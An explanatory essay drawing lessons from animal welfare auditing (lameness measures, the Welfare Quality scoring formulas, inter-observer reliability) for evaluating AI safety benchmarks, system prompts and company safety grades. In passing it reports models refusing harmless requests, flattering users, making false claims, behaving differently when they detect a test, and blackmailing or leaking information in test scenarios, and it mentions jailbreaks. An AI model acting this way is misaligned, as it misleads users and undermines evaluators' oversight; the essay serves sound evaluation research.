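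Face validity is weaker than any of these, since it means only that experts think a measure looks right. Knierim and Winckler reported in 2009 that every measure in the Welfare Quality protocol had face validity, but that researchers had not yet shown criterion or construct validity for most of them. Lameness was an exception. In one experiment, researchers used a local anaesthetic and found that pain caused most abnormal gaits. Another group found that cows' walking ability was related to how often they visited a milking robot.

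The researchers in the anaesthetic experiment could test the indicator without a perfect measure of pain, because they changed the pain and watched whether the indicator changed too. An AI evaluator could do something similar by deliberately training a flaw into a copy of a model and checking whether the test identifies that copy. If it does, the test can detect that flaw, though perhaps not one that arose in some other way.

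Other farm measures looked as plausible as lameness but did worse. Avoidance distance is how close a stranger can get before a cow backs away, and assessors use it as a sign of how people treat the herd. Studies found that it was at best a moderate predictor of how cows responded to people in other situations, and even the assessor's clothing could affect it.

Social licking is harder still to interpret, because it may be pleasant for the individual cow and still be a sign of tension in the herd. A cow being licked often half closes her eyes, as if enjoying it. But in a small pilot study, cows licked one another more when they had less space, and Knierim and Winckler's own data from 43 farms showed over three times as much licking among tethered cows as among loose ones. A high refusal rate in a model is similarly ambiguous, since it may mean that the model recognises dangerous requests or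 that it turns down harmless ones as well.

### Why a resource measure can mislead

According to Knierim and Winckler, resource and management measures may have low validity. Resources interact with one another and with the animal, as EFSA also notes, so their effects are largely unpredictable. Soft bedding, for example, may do little for cows that spend hours standing on concrete waiting to be milked.

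A long list of resources might be a better guide than a single one. Williams, Chaplin and colleagues (2024), in *Can an animal welfare risk assessment tool identify livestock at risk*, tested such a list on extensive cattle, sheep and goat farms in Australia. Their checklist has 18 risk factors, most of them about provision and management, such as poor fencing, too little feed, overstocking and failure to treat sick animals. A formula weights the factors and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. After each farm visit, officers first rated the animals' overall welfare on a sliding scale and then completed the checklist.

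The researchers developed the formula on one batch of visits and tested it on a later batch, where the checklist score accounted for about 81 per cent of the variation in the officers' ratings. That is a very close fit, but the same officer supplied both the score and the rating after the same visit. An officer who had already decided that the animals were doing badly might well mark down the fences too. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they expected some agreement because of it. They had no gold standard, meaning an accepted measure of the target, to check the score against.

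The study therefore shows that the checklist can reproduce an experienced officer's judgement, but not yet that it can identify farms where animals will suffer. To test this, Williams and colleagues propose following farms for several years to see which have repeat offences. An earlier study found that 27 per cent of people whose livestock had poor welfare reoffended, which should provide enough cases for a fair test. Reviews of AI developers could have the same problem. If the people who grade a company's safety policies also give the company an overall safety rating, the grades and the rating will probably agree whether or not the policies work.

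### Whether outcome measures agree with one another

Outcome measures have no gold standard either, so researchers often compare them with one another. For *Time-Consuming, but Necessary*, one assessor visited 51 English dairy farms in 2013 and 2014, spent 12 to 14 hours on each and recorded 96 outcome measures. The researchers hoped to find a few measures that could stand in for the rest, because a two-day assessment is far too long for a routine audit.

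They found little scope for cutting the list of measures. Every measure was correlated with at least one other, but most of the correlations were weak or moderate. Only 17 pairs were strongly correlated, and these were mostly versions of the same measure, such as dirty and very dirty hindquarters. The percentage of lame cows was correlated with 33 other measures, the most of any measure.

The researchers did not correct for the thousands of pairs they tested. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would link lameness to about five of the other 94 numerical measures (94 × 0.05 = 4.7). It was linked to 33, so lameness does seem to be connected with many other aspects of a herd. Two measures had only one correlation each, which could easily be due to chance.

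The team also looked for an "iceberg indicator", a single measure that reflects the overall state of a herd. They built a composite welfare scale from how the measures varied together, and recalculated it without each measure before testing that measure against it. The percentage of lame cows and the assessor's impressions of how calm and how happy the cows looked performed best. Each put just over half the farms in the correct quarter of the scale, compared with a quarter of farms expected by chance. The scale captured only 17 per cent of the variation in the data, so it was a limited summary of welfare.

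*Time-Consuming, but Necessary* acknowledges a circularity. To test whether lameness predicts welfare, researchers need a measure of welfare, and the best they can build is a scale made up of measures like lameness. Leaving lameness out of the scale helps, but the scale still contains measures correlated with it. Removing those too would leave almost nothing for lameness to predict.

Welfare has several parts, and a cow can be well fed, unafraid and lame, so individual measures can be valid even when they correlate weakly with each other. But when the correlations are weak, an auditor who finds little lameness should be slow to conclude anything about the other parts of welfare.

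### When changing the process changes the outcome

A process measure is also worth including in an audit if changing the process changes the outcome. This is a stricter test than correlation. Farms with good floors may have fewer lame cows because of the floors, or because farmers who look after floors also look after their cows' feet. In *Uptake and effectiveness of interventions to reduce claw lesions*, Barker, Wright and colleagues (2012) point out that strong evidence of a cause comes from removing a risk and seeing whether the disease becomes less common.

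One of the better results comes from hens. In flocks that are free to move around, hens often peck at each other's feathers, which is painful and can lead to cannibalism. Lambton, Nicol and colleagues (2013), in *A bespoke management package can reduce levels of injurious pecking*, searched the scientific literature and found 46 management strategies that might reduce pecking. One, according to the University of Bristol's *The Bristol Pecking Project*, is to provide more natural shelter outdoors, which encourages hens to use the range. The researchers designed a package of strategies for each of 53 flocks and compared these flocks with 47 control flocks that got no advice. They scored the birds' plumage and watched for pecking at 20, 30 and 40 weeks of age.

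The flocks with a package used more of the strategies and had less plumage damage (P = 0.003) and less severe pecking (P = 0.019). Across all 100 flocks, those with more strategies also had less plumage damage and fewer deaths. The comparison between flocks with and without a package is the stronger evidence, because farmers who adopt many strategies unprompted may simply be more attentive.

The benefit was real but limited. Palczynski, Buller and colleagues report in *Farmer attitudes to injurious pecking in laying hens* that an average of 84.1 per cent of the birds in a flock still had some plumage damage at 40 weeks, and that farms used only about half of the 46 strategies. An auditor could count strategies to learn which flocks were probably doing better than others, but would have to look at the hens to know whether a flock was in good condition.

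The number of changes that farmers report may not predict whether welfare improves. For *Animal welfare initiatives improve feather cover of cage-free laying hens* (Mullan, Szmaragd and colleagues, 2016), assessors asked farmers in two assurance schemes what they had done in the past year to improve welfare. Neither the number of changes nor experts' opinions of how promising they were predicted whether feather loss fell. Enrichment of the hen house was the only type of change that predicted a reduction, and only for feather loss on the head and neck.

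Trials on lameness in dairy cows have been more disappointing. Bell, Bell and colleagues (2009), in *The development, implementation and testing of a lameness control programme*, ran a randomised trial on 60 farms. The programme generally failed, mainly because farmers did not carry it out. The farms' risk scores were still informative, since lameness also tended to change on farms where the risk changed.

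Barker and colleagues then paired similar herds and randomly chose one of each pair to get advice. A vet visited the 22 herds in the advice group and recommended up to 16 changes at each. Researchers inspected the 18 control herds but recommended nothing. After a year there was no significant difference between the groups. Severe lameness fell from 11.2 to 9.2 per cent of cows in the advice group and from 8.6 to 8.2 per cent in the control group.

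Low uptake was again part of the explanation. Farmers made 81 of the 259 recommended changes, and none widened a passageway or replaced their cubicles. But some of the advice may have been wrong. The four farms that fully corrected their cubicle dimensions had 43 per cent fewer sole ulcers than farms where cubicles had never been a problem, but 94 per cent more white line disease, another claw disorder. Both diseases were more common on the six farms that put down enough extra bedding. Most of these farmers used sawdust, which Barker and colleagues suspect is abrasive. With so few farms, these results could be flukes, but an auditor who gave credit for extra sawdust would have had no good evidence for doing so.

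*Evaluating an intervention to reduce lameness in dairy cattle* (Main, Leach and colleagues, 2012) reports a three-year study of 189 farms. The researchers gave 117 farms advice and help with making changes, and only monitored the other 72. Lameness fell by 11.9 percentage points in both groups, from 33.3 to 21.4 per cent with support and from 38.9 to 27.0 per cent without it. A statistical model that allowed for the different starting points showed a steeper fall over time with support. However, the researchers had not assigned farms at random, and they concluded that the contribution of the support was hard to define. They had also told every farmer which cows were lame, so the monitoring may itself have helped.

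Barker and colleagues cite two successful trials that help to explain the failures. In one, researchers added the vitamin biotin to the feed of only some cows in a herd, and white line disease fell by about half. In the other, a plan for preventing mastitis, an infection of the udder, reduced cases by 22 per cent in 26 herds compared with 26 control herds. The mastitis plan drew on years of clinical trials of individual measures, whereas the lameness plans relied on suspected risks. Farmers also followed more of the mastitis plan, and nearly all of those who followed most of it saw an improvement.

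A process measure is only as good as the evidence that the practice works and that people carry it out properly. Checking the feed for biotin meets this standard for white line disease, but checking that a farmer has a lameness plan does not.

### What AI safety benchmarks measure

Most outcome evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, and researchers have only recently begun to examine the validity of benchmarks on a large scale. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks, for example, were often meant to measure concepts that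 people disagree about, such as "harmlessness".

It is hard to check a new benchmark against an old one if nobody has validated the old one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by comparing many benchmarks at once. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure. Then they compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. A rank correlation of +1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Two tests of bias should rank models similarly (convergence), and more similarly than a test of bias and a test of reasoning do (discrimination).

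Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, because those with the same label frequently produced only weakly correlated rankings of models. Some may be bad tests, or they may be good tests of different things. Either way, a good result on one test of "refusal" is weak evidence of how the model would do on another.

BBQ is a widely used benchmark of questions designed to reveal social bias. It seems mislabelled, because its accuracy score ranks models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. Companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a model, so a company could appear to have reduced bias when it had only trained a model that reasons better.

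The larger worry is that safety scores in general may track models' overall capability. Desai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with overall capability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that larger models do better at most tasks, so the "capability" that researchers extract from a set of scores with standard statistical methods is often a stand-in for model size. Two safety tests could likewise agree because larger models do better on both. Capability can also make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which could produce harmful output, such as a weapon design, that the much weaker GPT-2 could not.

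Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined this question for AI agents by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and testing the models' general knowledge. The answer depended on the benchmark and even on the choice of score. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each was unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at +0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but their accuracy on the safe records alone correlated at only +0.16.

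R-Judge's headline score has a simpler fault. The score, called F1, combines recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches) with precision (the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A model that answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Since 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, its precision is 0.527 and its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored. Similarly, a farm assessor who called every cow lame would never miss a lame cow. Calculating the score that such a strategy would get is a quick test of an indicator's validity, and it needs no gold standard.

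AgentHarm has a different weakness. It gives agents harmful tasks and scores safety by how little of each task they complete, regardless of whether they refuse, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that declines. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of 18 models. It is a small model that had one of the lowest scores on a hard science test and labelled almost every safe record in R-Judge as unsafe, so incompetence may partly explain its good result. Incompetence is also a poor safeguard, since the next version will probably be more competent.

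AgentHarm results agreed with those of a separate test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, though the plausible range ran from +0.17 to +0.97. This is evidence of AgentHarm's criterion validity as a measure of how readily models comply with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues stress that this does not make it a measure of safety in general.

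*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, one of five benchmarks that the HELM Safety leaderboard averages into a single score. It starts from the principle that a test can measure a tendency to decline harmful requests only if that tendency exists. If models that refuse to help with malware are no more likely than others to refuse to help with fraud, the score has no single trait to measure.

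### From behaviour under test to behaviour in use

An auditor usually wants to know how a model will behave when people use it, which is a question of predictive validity. Few benchmarks closely resemble real use. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and under a third of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers 210 safety benchmarks, 68 per cent of which rely on isolated single exchanges. Such a test would miss a model that refuses a dangerous request at first but complies after an hour of conversation.

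A model may also recognise danger without avoiding it. Wang and colleagues compared models' results on R-Judge, which tests how well they judge other agents' conduct, with their behaviour in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models that judged better tended to behave better, but the correlation fell from +0.41 among 18 models to +0.23 among 25. Models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse in these scenarios (−0.44), though they tended to do better at ordinary customer-service tasks (+0.60). On these figures, a company that chose the most capable model would have completed more of those tasks but faced a greater risk of blackmail.

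These comparisons are still between one test and another. To establish predictive validity, someone would have to compare models' rates of misbehaviour in tests with their rates among real users, across enough models to see whether the two are correlated. Developers hold the records of real use, so outsiders cannot do this without their help. The comparison would also have to account for models that behave differently when they detect a test.

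### Why written instructions are weak evidence of behaviour

A system prompt is a set of instructions in ordinary language that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Auditors can read one much more easily than they can examine a model's internal workings, and it may contain exactly the instruction they hope to find, such as not to help anyone make a weapon. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, argue that a system prompt shows what the developer intends but does not establish what the model will do.

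Their argument resembles the one Knierim and Winckler make about resources on farms. The effect of an instruction varies with its phrasing, the length of the conversation, the other safeguards in place and the model itself. Even models from the same family can respond differently. An instruction to be "truthful" also doesn't specify whether the model should cite sources, admit uncertainty or challenge a false premise.

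In two incidents, changing a system prompt clearly changed a model's behaviour, but an auditor could not have told by how much from reading the prompt. In 2025, someone at xAI made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, which then made false claims about a "white genocide" until the company reversed the change. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt after users complained that the model flattered them. Both models needed further adjustments.

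If a regulator certified prompts, a company could also easily mislead it by writing an exemplary prompt and using further training to push the model in another direction. Neumann and colleagues still consider prompts useful as documentation, since a dated record of changes can help investigators work out when a model's behaviour shifted and who approved the change.

A safety framework instructs the company's staff, not the model, so it affects the model's behaviour less directly than a system prompt does. If a system prompt is weak evidence of how the model behaves, a framework on its own should be weaker evidence.

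### Which AI process measures have a tested link to outcomes

The evidence that an indicator tracks real safety is strongest for safety training. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on how AI agents fail, reports that fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) aimed specifically at safety made agents substantially less vulnerable than growth in general capability alone would predict. As in the trials of biotin and the mastitis plan, researchers changed the process and the outcome improved, although the outcome was still behaviour in tests.

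The effect of the training depends on what it contains and how well it transfers to new situations. An auditor could usefully check whether the developer applied a method that others have tested to the model it released.

System prompts have a demonstrated but unreliable effect, so a developer needs to measure it again whenever the prompt or the model changes. Most of what auditors now check, including published frameworks, named risk officers, reports to the board and incident procedures, seems never to have been tested in a trial. These practices may well be worthwhile, but the evidence for them is about as strong as it was for the advice in the lameness trials. Experts recommend them for sensible reasons, and nobody has yet shown that models become safer when a company adopts them.

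There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups for a trial like the one with 100 flocks of hens. A single company could still test some practices internally, for instance by assigning a second reviewer to a random half of its safety assessments and checking whether those assessments missed fewer problems that were discovered later.

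## Combining indicators into one grade

Even if every indicator is valid, somebody has to decide how much each one counts toward a farm's or company's single grade, and whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. A herd with many lame cows but spotless water troughs could get a good or a bad grade, depending on those two choices.

The Welfare Quality protocol for dairy cows is the most elaborate attempt in animal welfare science to combine indicators into one grade. Its designers published their formulas, so other researchers could test the grade and found that it depended far more on the cows' drinkers than anyone had intended.

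### From 27 measures to one category

The protocol has 27 measures for dairy cows, or more in papers that list moderate and severe lameness separately. It groups the measures under 12 criteria, such as absence of injuries. Only 11 are scored on a dairy farm, because nobody has yet developed a measure of thermal comfort for cattle. The protocol then combines the criterion scores into scores for four principles (good feeding, good housing, good health and appropriate behaviour), which determine the farm's overall category.

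In the first step, the assessor's figures become criterion scores from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). The method varies with the measure. For lameness, Welfare Quality uses an index that gives severe cases more weight:

index = 100 − (2 × % moderately lame + 7 × % severely lame) ÷ 7

A herd with 21 per cent of its cows moderately lame and 10 per cent severely lame has an index of 100 − (2 × 21 + 7 × 10) ÷ 7 = 84. A curve fitted to experts' judgements then converts the index into a score.

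To score disease, the protocol sets an alarm threshold for each health problem and a warning threshold at half that level. For nasal discharge, these are 10 and 5 per cent of cows. The protocol counts the warnings and alarms, gives the alarms more weight and converts the total into a score. Thirst is scored by inspecting the drinkers, because animals show visible signs of dehydration only in extreme cases. The assessor answers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are enough drinkers and whether they are clean, and each path through the questions leads to a fixed score.

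The second step combines criteria into principles with a formula called a Choquet integral, which limits how far good scores can compensate for bad ones. It starts from the lowest score and adds only a fraction of each improvement above it. For three criteria with scores *a*, *b* and *c*, from lowest to highest:

principle score = *a* + *m* × (*b* − *a*) + *n* × (*c* − *b*)

The fractions *m* and *n* depend on which criteria did better. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a herd scores 20, 60 and 90, and the fractions are 0.3 and 0.15. The principle score is 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.15 × 30 = 36.5, while a plain average would be 56.7. A farmer gains most by improving the worst score, because raising it by 10 points would add 7 points to the result, compared with 1.5 for the same increase in the best score.

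The last step uses thresholds instead of an average. These are the published ones, after the 5-point margin that the protocol allows:

| Category | Every principle scores at least | In addition |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 50 | Two score at least 75 |
| Enhanced | 15 | Two score at least 50 |
| Acceptable | 5 | Three score at least 15 |
| Not classified | No minimum | The herd misses the other categories |

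A hypothetical herd scores 55 for feeding, 52 for housing, 16 for health and 20 for behaviour. All four scores are above 15 and two are above 50, so the herd is graded enhanced. If some drinkers then become dirty and the feeding score falls to 40, only one score is above 50 and the herd drops to acceptable, though no cow's health has changed. If the farmer instead keeps the drinkers clean and raises the health score from 16 to 48, the herd is still graded enhanced.

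The thresholds also reflect what farms could achieve, so "acceptable" is partly a judgement about how many farms a scheme can realistically fail. *Aggregating animal welfare indicators* (Sandøe, Corr and colleagues, 2019) reports that the designers considered a stricter rule, under which a herd would have to reach a category's threshold on all four principles. They rejected it as unrealistic because it would have left half the farms they had visited unclassified and rated the other half only acceptable. *Overall assessment of animal welfare* describes how they tried several rules on 69 dairy farms and compared the results with observers' general impressions.

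### How the drinkers came to decide the grade

Heath, Browne and colleagues (2014), in *Navigating the iceberg*, fully assessed 92 dairy farms in England and Wales to see whether a few measures could replace the rest. Every farm was graded either acceptable or enhanced. The thirst criterion alone predicted a farm's grade 88 per cent of the time, and adding more measures generally did not improve the prediction. In theory, an assessor could have made this prediction in 15 minutes without examining the cows.

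Heath and colleagues thought the result was more likely an unintended consequence of how the protocol combines its measures than evidence that drinkers reveal the state of a herd. *Sensitivity of the integrated welfare quality® scores to changing values* supports this with data from 491 European herds. The researchers replaced each herd's values with the lowest and highest possible ones and measured how the scores changed. Drinkers had much more influence than lameness or mortality, partly because of the number of measures in each criterion, which nobody had meant to act as a weight. The thirst criterion depends on only a few facts about drinkers, so each can change the score a lot, while each disease is one of about ten in its criterion.

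Scientists trained to use the protocol would have weighted its measures differently. Thirteen of them ranked the measures by importance to a herd's welfare, putting lameness first, body condition second, and water flow near the bottom. But in the 491 herds, having at least two drinkers available to each cow was the strongest predictor of an enhanced grade, and water flow was the second strongest.

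Even if drinkers are as good a guide to thirst as EFSA believes, thirst should not settle the whole grade.

The weighting also affects what a farmer has reason to fix. De Vries and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating results of the welfare quality multi-criteria evaluation model*, studied 196 Dutch herds and asked which single improvement would most often lift a herd into the next category. For herds in the lowest category it was adding drinkers, and for acceptable herds it was reducing the share of cows that bumped into the stall when they lay down. Improving a single health measure seldom made much difference, so a farmer in the lowest category who needs a better grade on a limited budget has more reason to add drinkers than to treat the cows' feet.

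The categories still carried some information. In the Dutch study, herds in the lowest category had more severely lame cows and more very thin cows than acceptable herds, and acceptable herds had more cows with wounds than enhanced herds. But enhanced herds had more diarrhoea, and with one exception, a high rate of lameness did not put a herd in the lowest category.

### What an average can hide

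Some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect weights, because the protocol adds up problems across the herd without recording which cows have them. Sandøe and colleagues compare two farms with the same total of lameness, thinness and fear. On the first farm, a tenth of the cows have all of these problems, while on the second, the problems are spread over three tenths. Both farms get the same score, although each affected cow on the first farm suffers more.

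They also give figures for Danish broiler chickens, which researchers scored for gait from 0 (walks perfectly) to 5 (cannot walk). Between 1998/99 and 2011, the share of birds scoring 3 or more, the level at which they appear to suffer, fell from 30.1 to 3.9 per cent. But the share scoring 0 or 1 also fell, from 45.6 to 12.8 per cent, and most birds ended up with a mild abnormality. The average gait score therefore got worse, rising from 1.66 to 1.91, even though far fewer birds were severely lame. Someone who cares most about the worst-off birds would call this a great improvement, but someone who counts all discomfort equally might not.

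An AI evaluator faces the same choice when a new model makes more small mistakes than the old one but helps fewer people commit serious crimes. Any formula that settles it must include a judgement about how many minor failures are as bad as one major failure, and whoever writes the formula makes that judgement for everyone who reads the grade.

### Repairing the formula

The original project ran out of time to do a sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the result changes when each input changes. Lardy, Botreau and colleagues (2023) did this analysis in *Improvement of the Welfare Quality scoring model for dairy cows* and proposed two fixes.

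The first removes sudden jumps from the thirst score. Under the old rules, one extra drinker could change an answer from "no" to "yes" and put the herd on a different branch of the decision tree. The new version divides total trough length by the number of cows, converts the result into a score that rises gradually, and divides that score by a dirtiness rating from 1 to 3. With at least two drinkers and 5 centimetres of trough per cow, a herd scores 80 if the drinkers are clean and 40 if they are all partly dirty.

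The second repair deals with disease. Under the old rules, a herd in which half the cows had mastitis but nothing else was wrong would score about 64.5 out of 100, because it triggered only one alarm. The new version scores each disease separately, based on the judgements of nine welfare scientists, and combines the three lowest scores with a Choquet integral. As a result, the absence of six other diseases no longer makes up for an outbreak of mastitis.

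Lardy and colleagues tested both versions on simulated farms. They changed one input at a time by a fifth of its range and recorded how much each score changed, repeating this from 500 starting points. The repairs roughly halved the erratic effects in the thirst score. The influence of mastitis on the health principle rose by 54 per cent, and that of mortality rose by 14 per cent.

The overall category changed less than these figures suggest. The number of water bowls lost almost all its influence, but the cleanliness of the drinkers became the most influential input, at 0.39 on the researchers' scale. Cleanliness may look more influential than it is, because the original model treats drinkers as either clean or dirty, with nothing in between. The revision was meant to give health more influence, yet the figure for severely lame cows fell from 0.10 to 0.06. When disease scores fall, the score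 for the health principle falls too, and injuries, including lameness, then have less effect on it.

The new model hardly improved agreement with experts. On 44 farms rated by four animal scientists, it fitted their opinions slightly better than the old model, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (P = 0.061). On 60 Dutch farms rated by local vets, the two models matched the ratings equally well. The new model fixes known faults in the arithmetic, which is a good reason to adopt it, but there is little evidence yet that its overall grade is more accurate.

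### Grades for AI companies

The best-known grade for AI developers comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts used this evidence to give each company a letter grade in the domains they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

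Most of the indicators are process measures, such as whether a company has published a safety framework, signed the EU Code of Practice or answered the institute's own questionnaire, and whether it protects whistleblowers. Even the Risk Assessment domain mainly covers whether the company ran certain tests and let outsiders take part. Measured behaviour appears in the Current Harms domain, where four of the nine indicators are results from sets of safety benchmarks, including HELM Safety, and another covers reported incidents. The institute describes benchmark performance as a floor and says the domain probably understates real harm.

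The overall grade is the plain average of the six domains, so Current Harms counts for about 17 per cent. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, and each expert decides which matter most. If the experts weighted all nine Current Harms indicators equally, the four benchmark results would together make up about 7 per cent of a company's grade (4/9 × 1/6). With equal weighting within the other domains too, one of the four indicators on safety frameworks would count two and a half times as much as one of the ten on information sharing. The same accidental weighting gave drinkers their large influence in the dairy protocol, though here the experts can correct for it.

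The index's methodology does not include a sensitivity analysis, but the published scores allow a rough one. Meta ranks fourth overall with 1.32 points, ahead of Z.ai with 0.88, although Meta has a D- for Current Harms and Z.ai has a C-. For Z.ai to overtake Meta, Current Harms would have to count for between 38 and 49 per cent of the grade, with the other domains sharing the rest equally. This figure is a range because the letter grades don't give the exact domain scores. A modest change in the weights would therefore not put Z.ai ahead of Meta, but it could put Alibaba Cloud, which has 0.87 points, ahead of Z.ai. OpenAI has 2.28 points, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the report gives its grade as C in one place and C+ in another.

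The choice of rule for combining grades matters more than the weights. A plain average lets a company offset any weakness, however serious, with strengths elsewhere. If each company instead received its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. This rule would stop good disclosure from offsetting a missing plan for controlling advanced AI, but it would also give six of the nine companies the same grade, much like the strict rule that the dairy protocol's designers rejected.

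SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, produces a narrower rating that covers only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, such as whether the company states how much risk it will accept. The criteria have individual weights within four dimensions, and each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score. Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere.

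These ratings are based entirely on documents. Stelling and colleagues say they check whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a company could score well for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch anything. A company could also score well for commitments it then breaks. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but released Grok 4 without the usual model report.

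These ratings put Meta (21 per cent) just above Google DeepMind (20 per cent), while the Future of Life Institute's index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework makes firmer commitments, whereas the Institute's index also counts things like research and model reports. The one-point gap depends on the governance dimension, without which the two companies would tie at about 23 per cent.

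| | Welfare Quality, dairy cows | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Observations of cows, plus housing and records | Published documents, a company survey, some benchmark results | Safety frameworks only |
| Weights | Published formulas | Equal between domains; each expert's choice within them | Published for all 65 criteria |
| Can good scores offset bad ones? | Partly | Yes | Yes, as a rule |
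| Sensitivity analysis | By other researchers, after publication | None in the published methodology | None in the published methodology |

Stelling and colleagues published every score in the SaferAI ratings with its weight and the reasoning behind it, so outsiders could run a full sensitivity analysis. They could not do this for the Future of Life Institute's index, because the institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential. Readers cannot see whether a C means the experts agreed or is an average of A and F.

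### Why people want a single grade anyway

A shopper choosing milk will not read 27 measures. Welfare Quality was meant to support food labels, and Sandøe and colleagues accept that a label people can understand requires some kind of aggregation. Without a grade, each buyer would still have to weigh the measures, usually with less knowledge than the experts, or go by price.

A grade can also put pressure on companies. The Future of Life Institute says it wants to make safety practices comparable so that reputation offsets the commercial rewards for cutting corners. Newspapers are more likely to report that no company scored above a C+ than to print results on 37 indicators for nine companies. But buyers may think the grade measures more than it does. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for business software buyers, warns that the scores do not certify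 how safely a model performs in use.

One compromise is to publish the separate scores beside the grade. *A weak point analysis of welfare in Danish dairy herds* assessed herds with two protocols that combine their measures differently, and the herds showed similar problem areas on individual criteria under both. Sandøe and colleagues also discuss cut-offs for single measures, so that a herd with too much severe lameness would fail whatever its other scores. Setting such a cut-off requires agreement on how much lameness is too much, but not on how to weigh lameness against other measures, such as the cleanliness of drinkers.

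## Whether two auditors reach the same finding

A cut-off for severe lameness is fair only if different assessors would count about the same number of severely lame cows in the same herd. If the limit is 10 per cent, and one assessor would record 8 per cent and another 14, the farm's certificate depends on which assessor visits.

*Interobserver reliability of the ‘Welfare Quality® Animal Welfare Assessment Protocol’* (Czycholl, Kniese and colleagues, 2016) defines inter-observer reliability as how far trained observers agree when they examine the same thing at the same time and in identical conditions. Test-retest reliability concerns repeated assessments. Neither guarantees validity, since two assessors can agree perfectly about something that has little to do with welfare.

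### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two auditors give the same answer. It makes them look better than they are, because they would agree on some cases by luck. Two people who each pick 5 of 100 cows at random and call them lame will still agree on about 90 of the 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

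Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each auditor uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

Kappa in this form suits yes-or-no findings and other categories. For quantities, such as the percentage of lame cows, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC):

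ICC = variance between farms ÷ (variance between farms + variance between observers + residual variance)

The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between farms. Unlike a rank correlation, this version of the ICC falls when one auditor is consistently harsher than another. Suppose one auditor records 10, 20 and 30 per cent of cows as lame on three farms, and another records 20, 30 and 40 per cent. Their rank correlation is 1 because they put the farms in the same order. But the variance between farms is 100 and the variance between auditors is 50, so the ICC is 100 ÷ (100 + 50) = 0.67.

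The ICC also depends on how much the farms differ. If the first auditor had recorded 18, 20 and 22 per cent, and the second had again recorded 10 points more on each farm, the ICC would be 4 ÷ 54 = 0.07. The auditors would disagree by the same amount as before, but that amount would now be much larger than the differences between the farms. A low ICC can therefore result from careless observers or from very similar farms, and Czycholl and colleagues advise calculating several measures together for this reason.

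### When problems are rare

Kappa has a similar problem when nearly all cases are clean. In both invented examples below, two auditors agree on 90 of 100 cases.

| | Each flags 5 cases, none in common | Each flags 50 cases, 45 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 0 | 45 |
| Only one flags | 10 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 90 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.905 | 0.50 |
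| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Bangdiwala's B | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Two observers can agree on almost every animal and still have a low kappa, which is often called the kappa paradox. In *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators* (Giammarino, Mattiello and colleagues, 2021), two observers checked 388 dairy goats on nine farms for lopsided udders. One was a vet with more than ten years' experience of dairy goats and the other had none, though both had taken the same one-day course. On two of the farms they agreed on 97 per cent of the goats, yet kappa was 0.78 on one and 0.00 on the other. Kappa was zero because one observer had put every goat on that farm in the same category, so the agreement was no greater than chance would predict.

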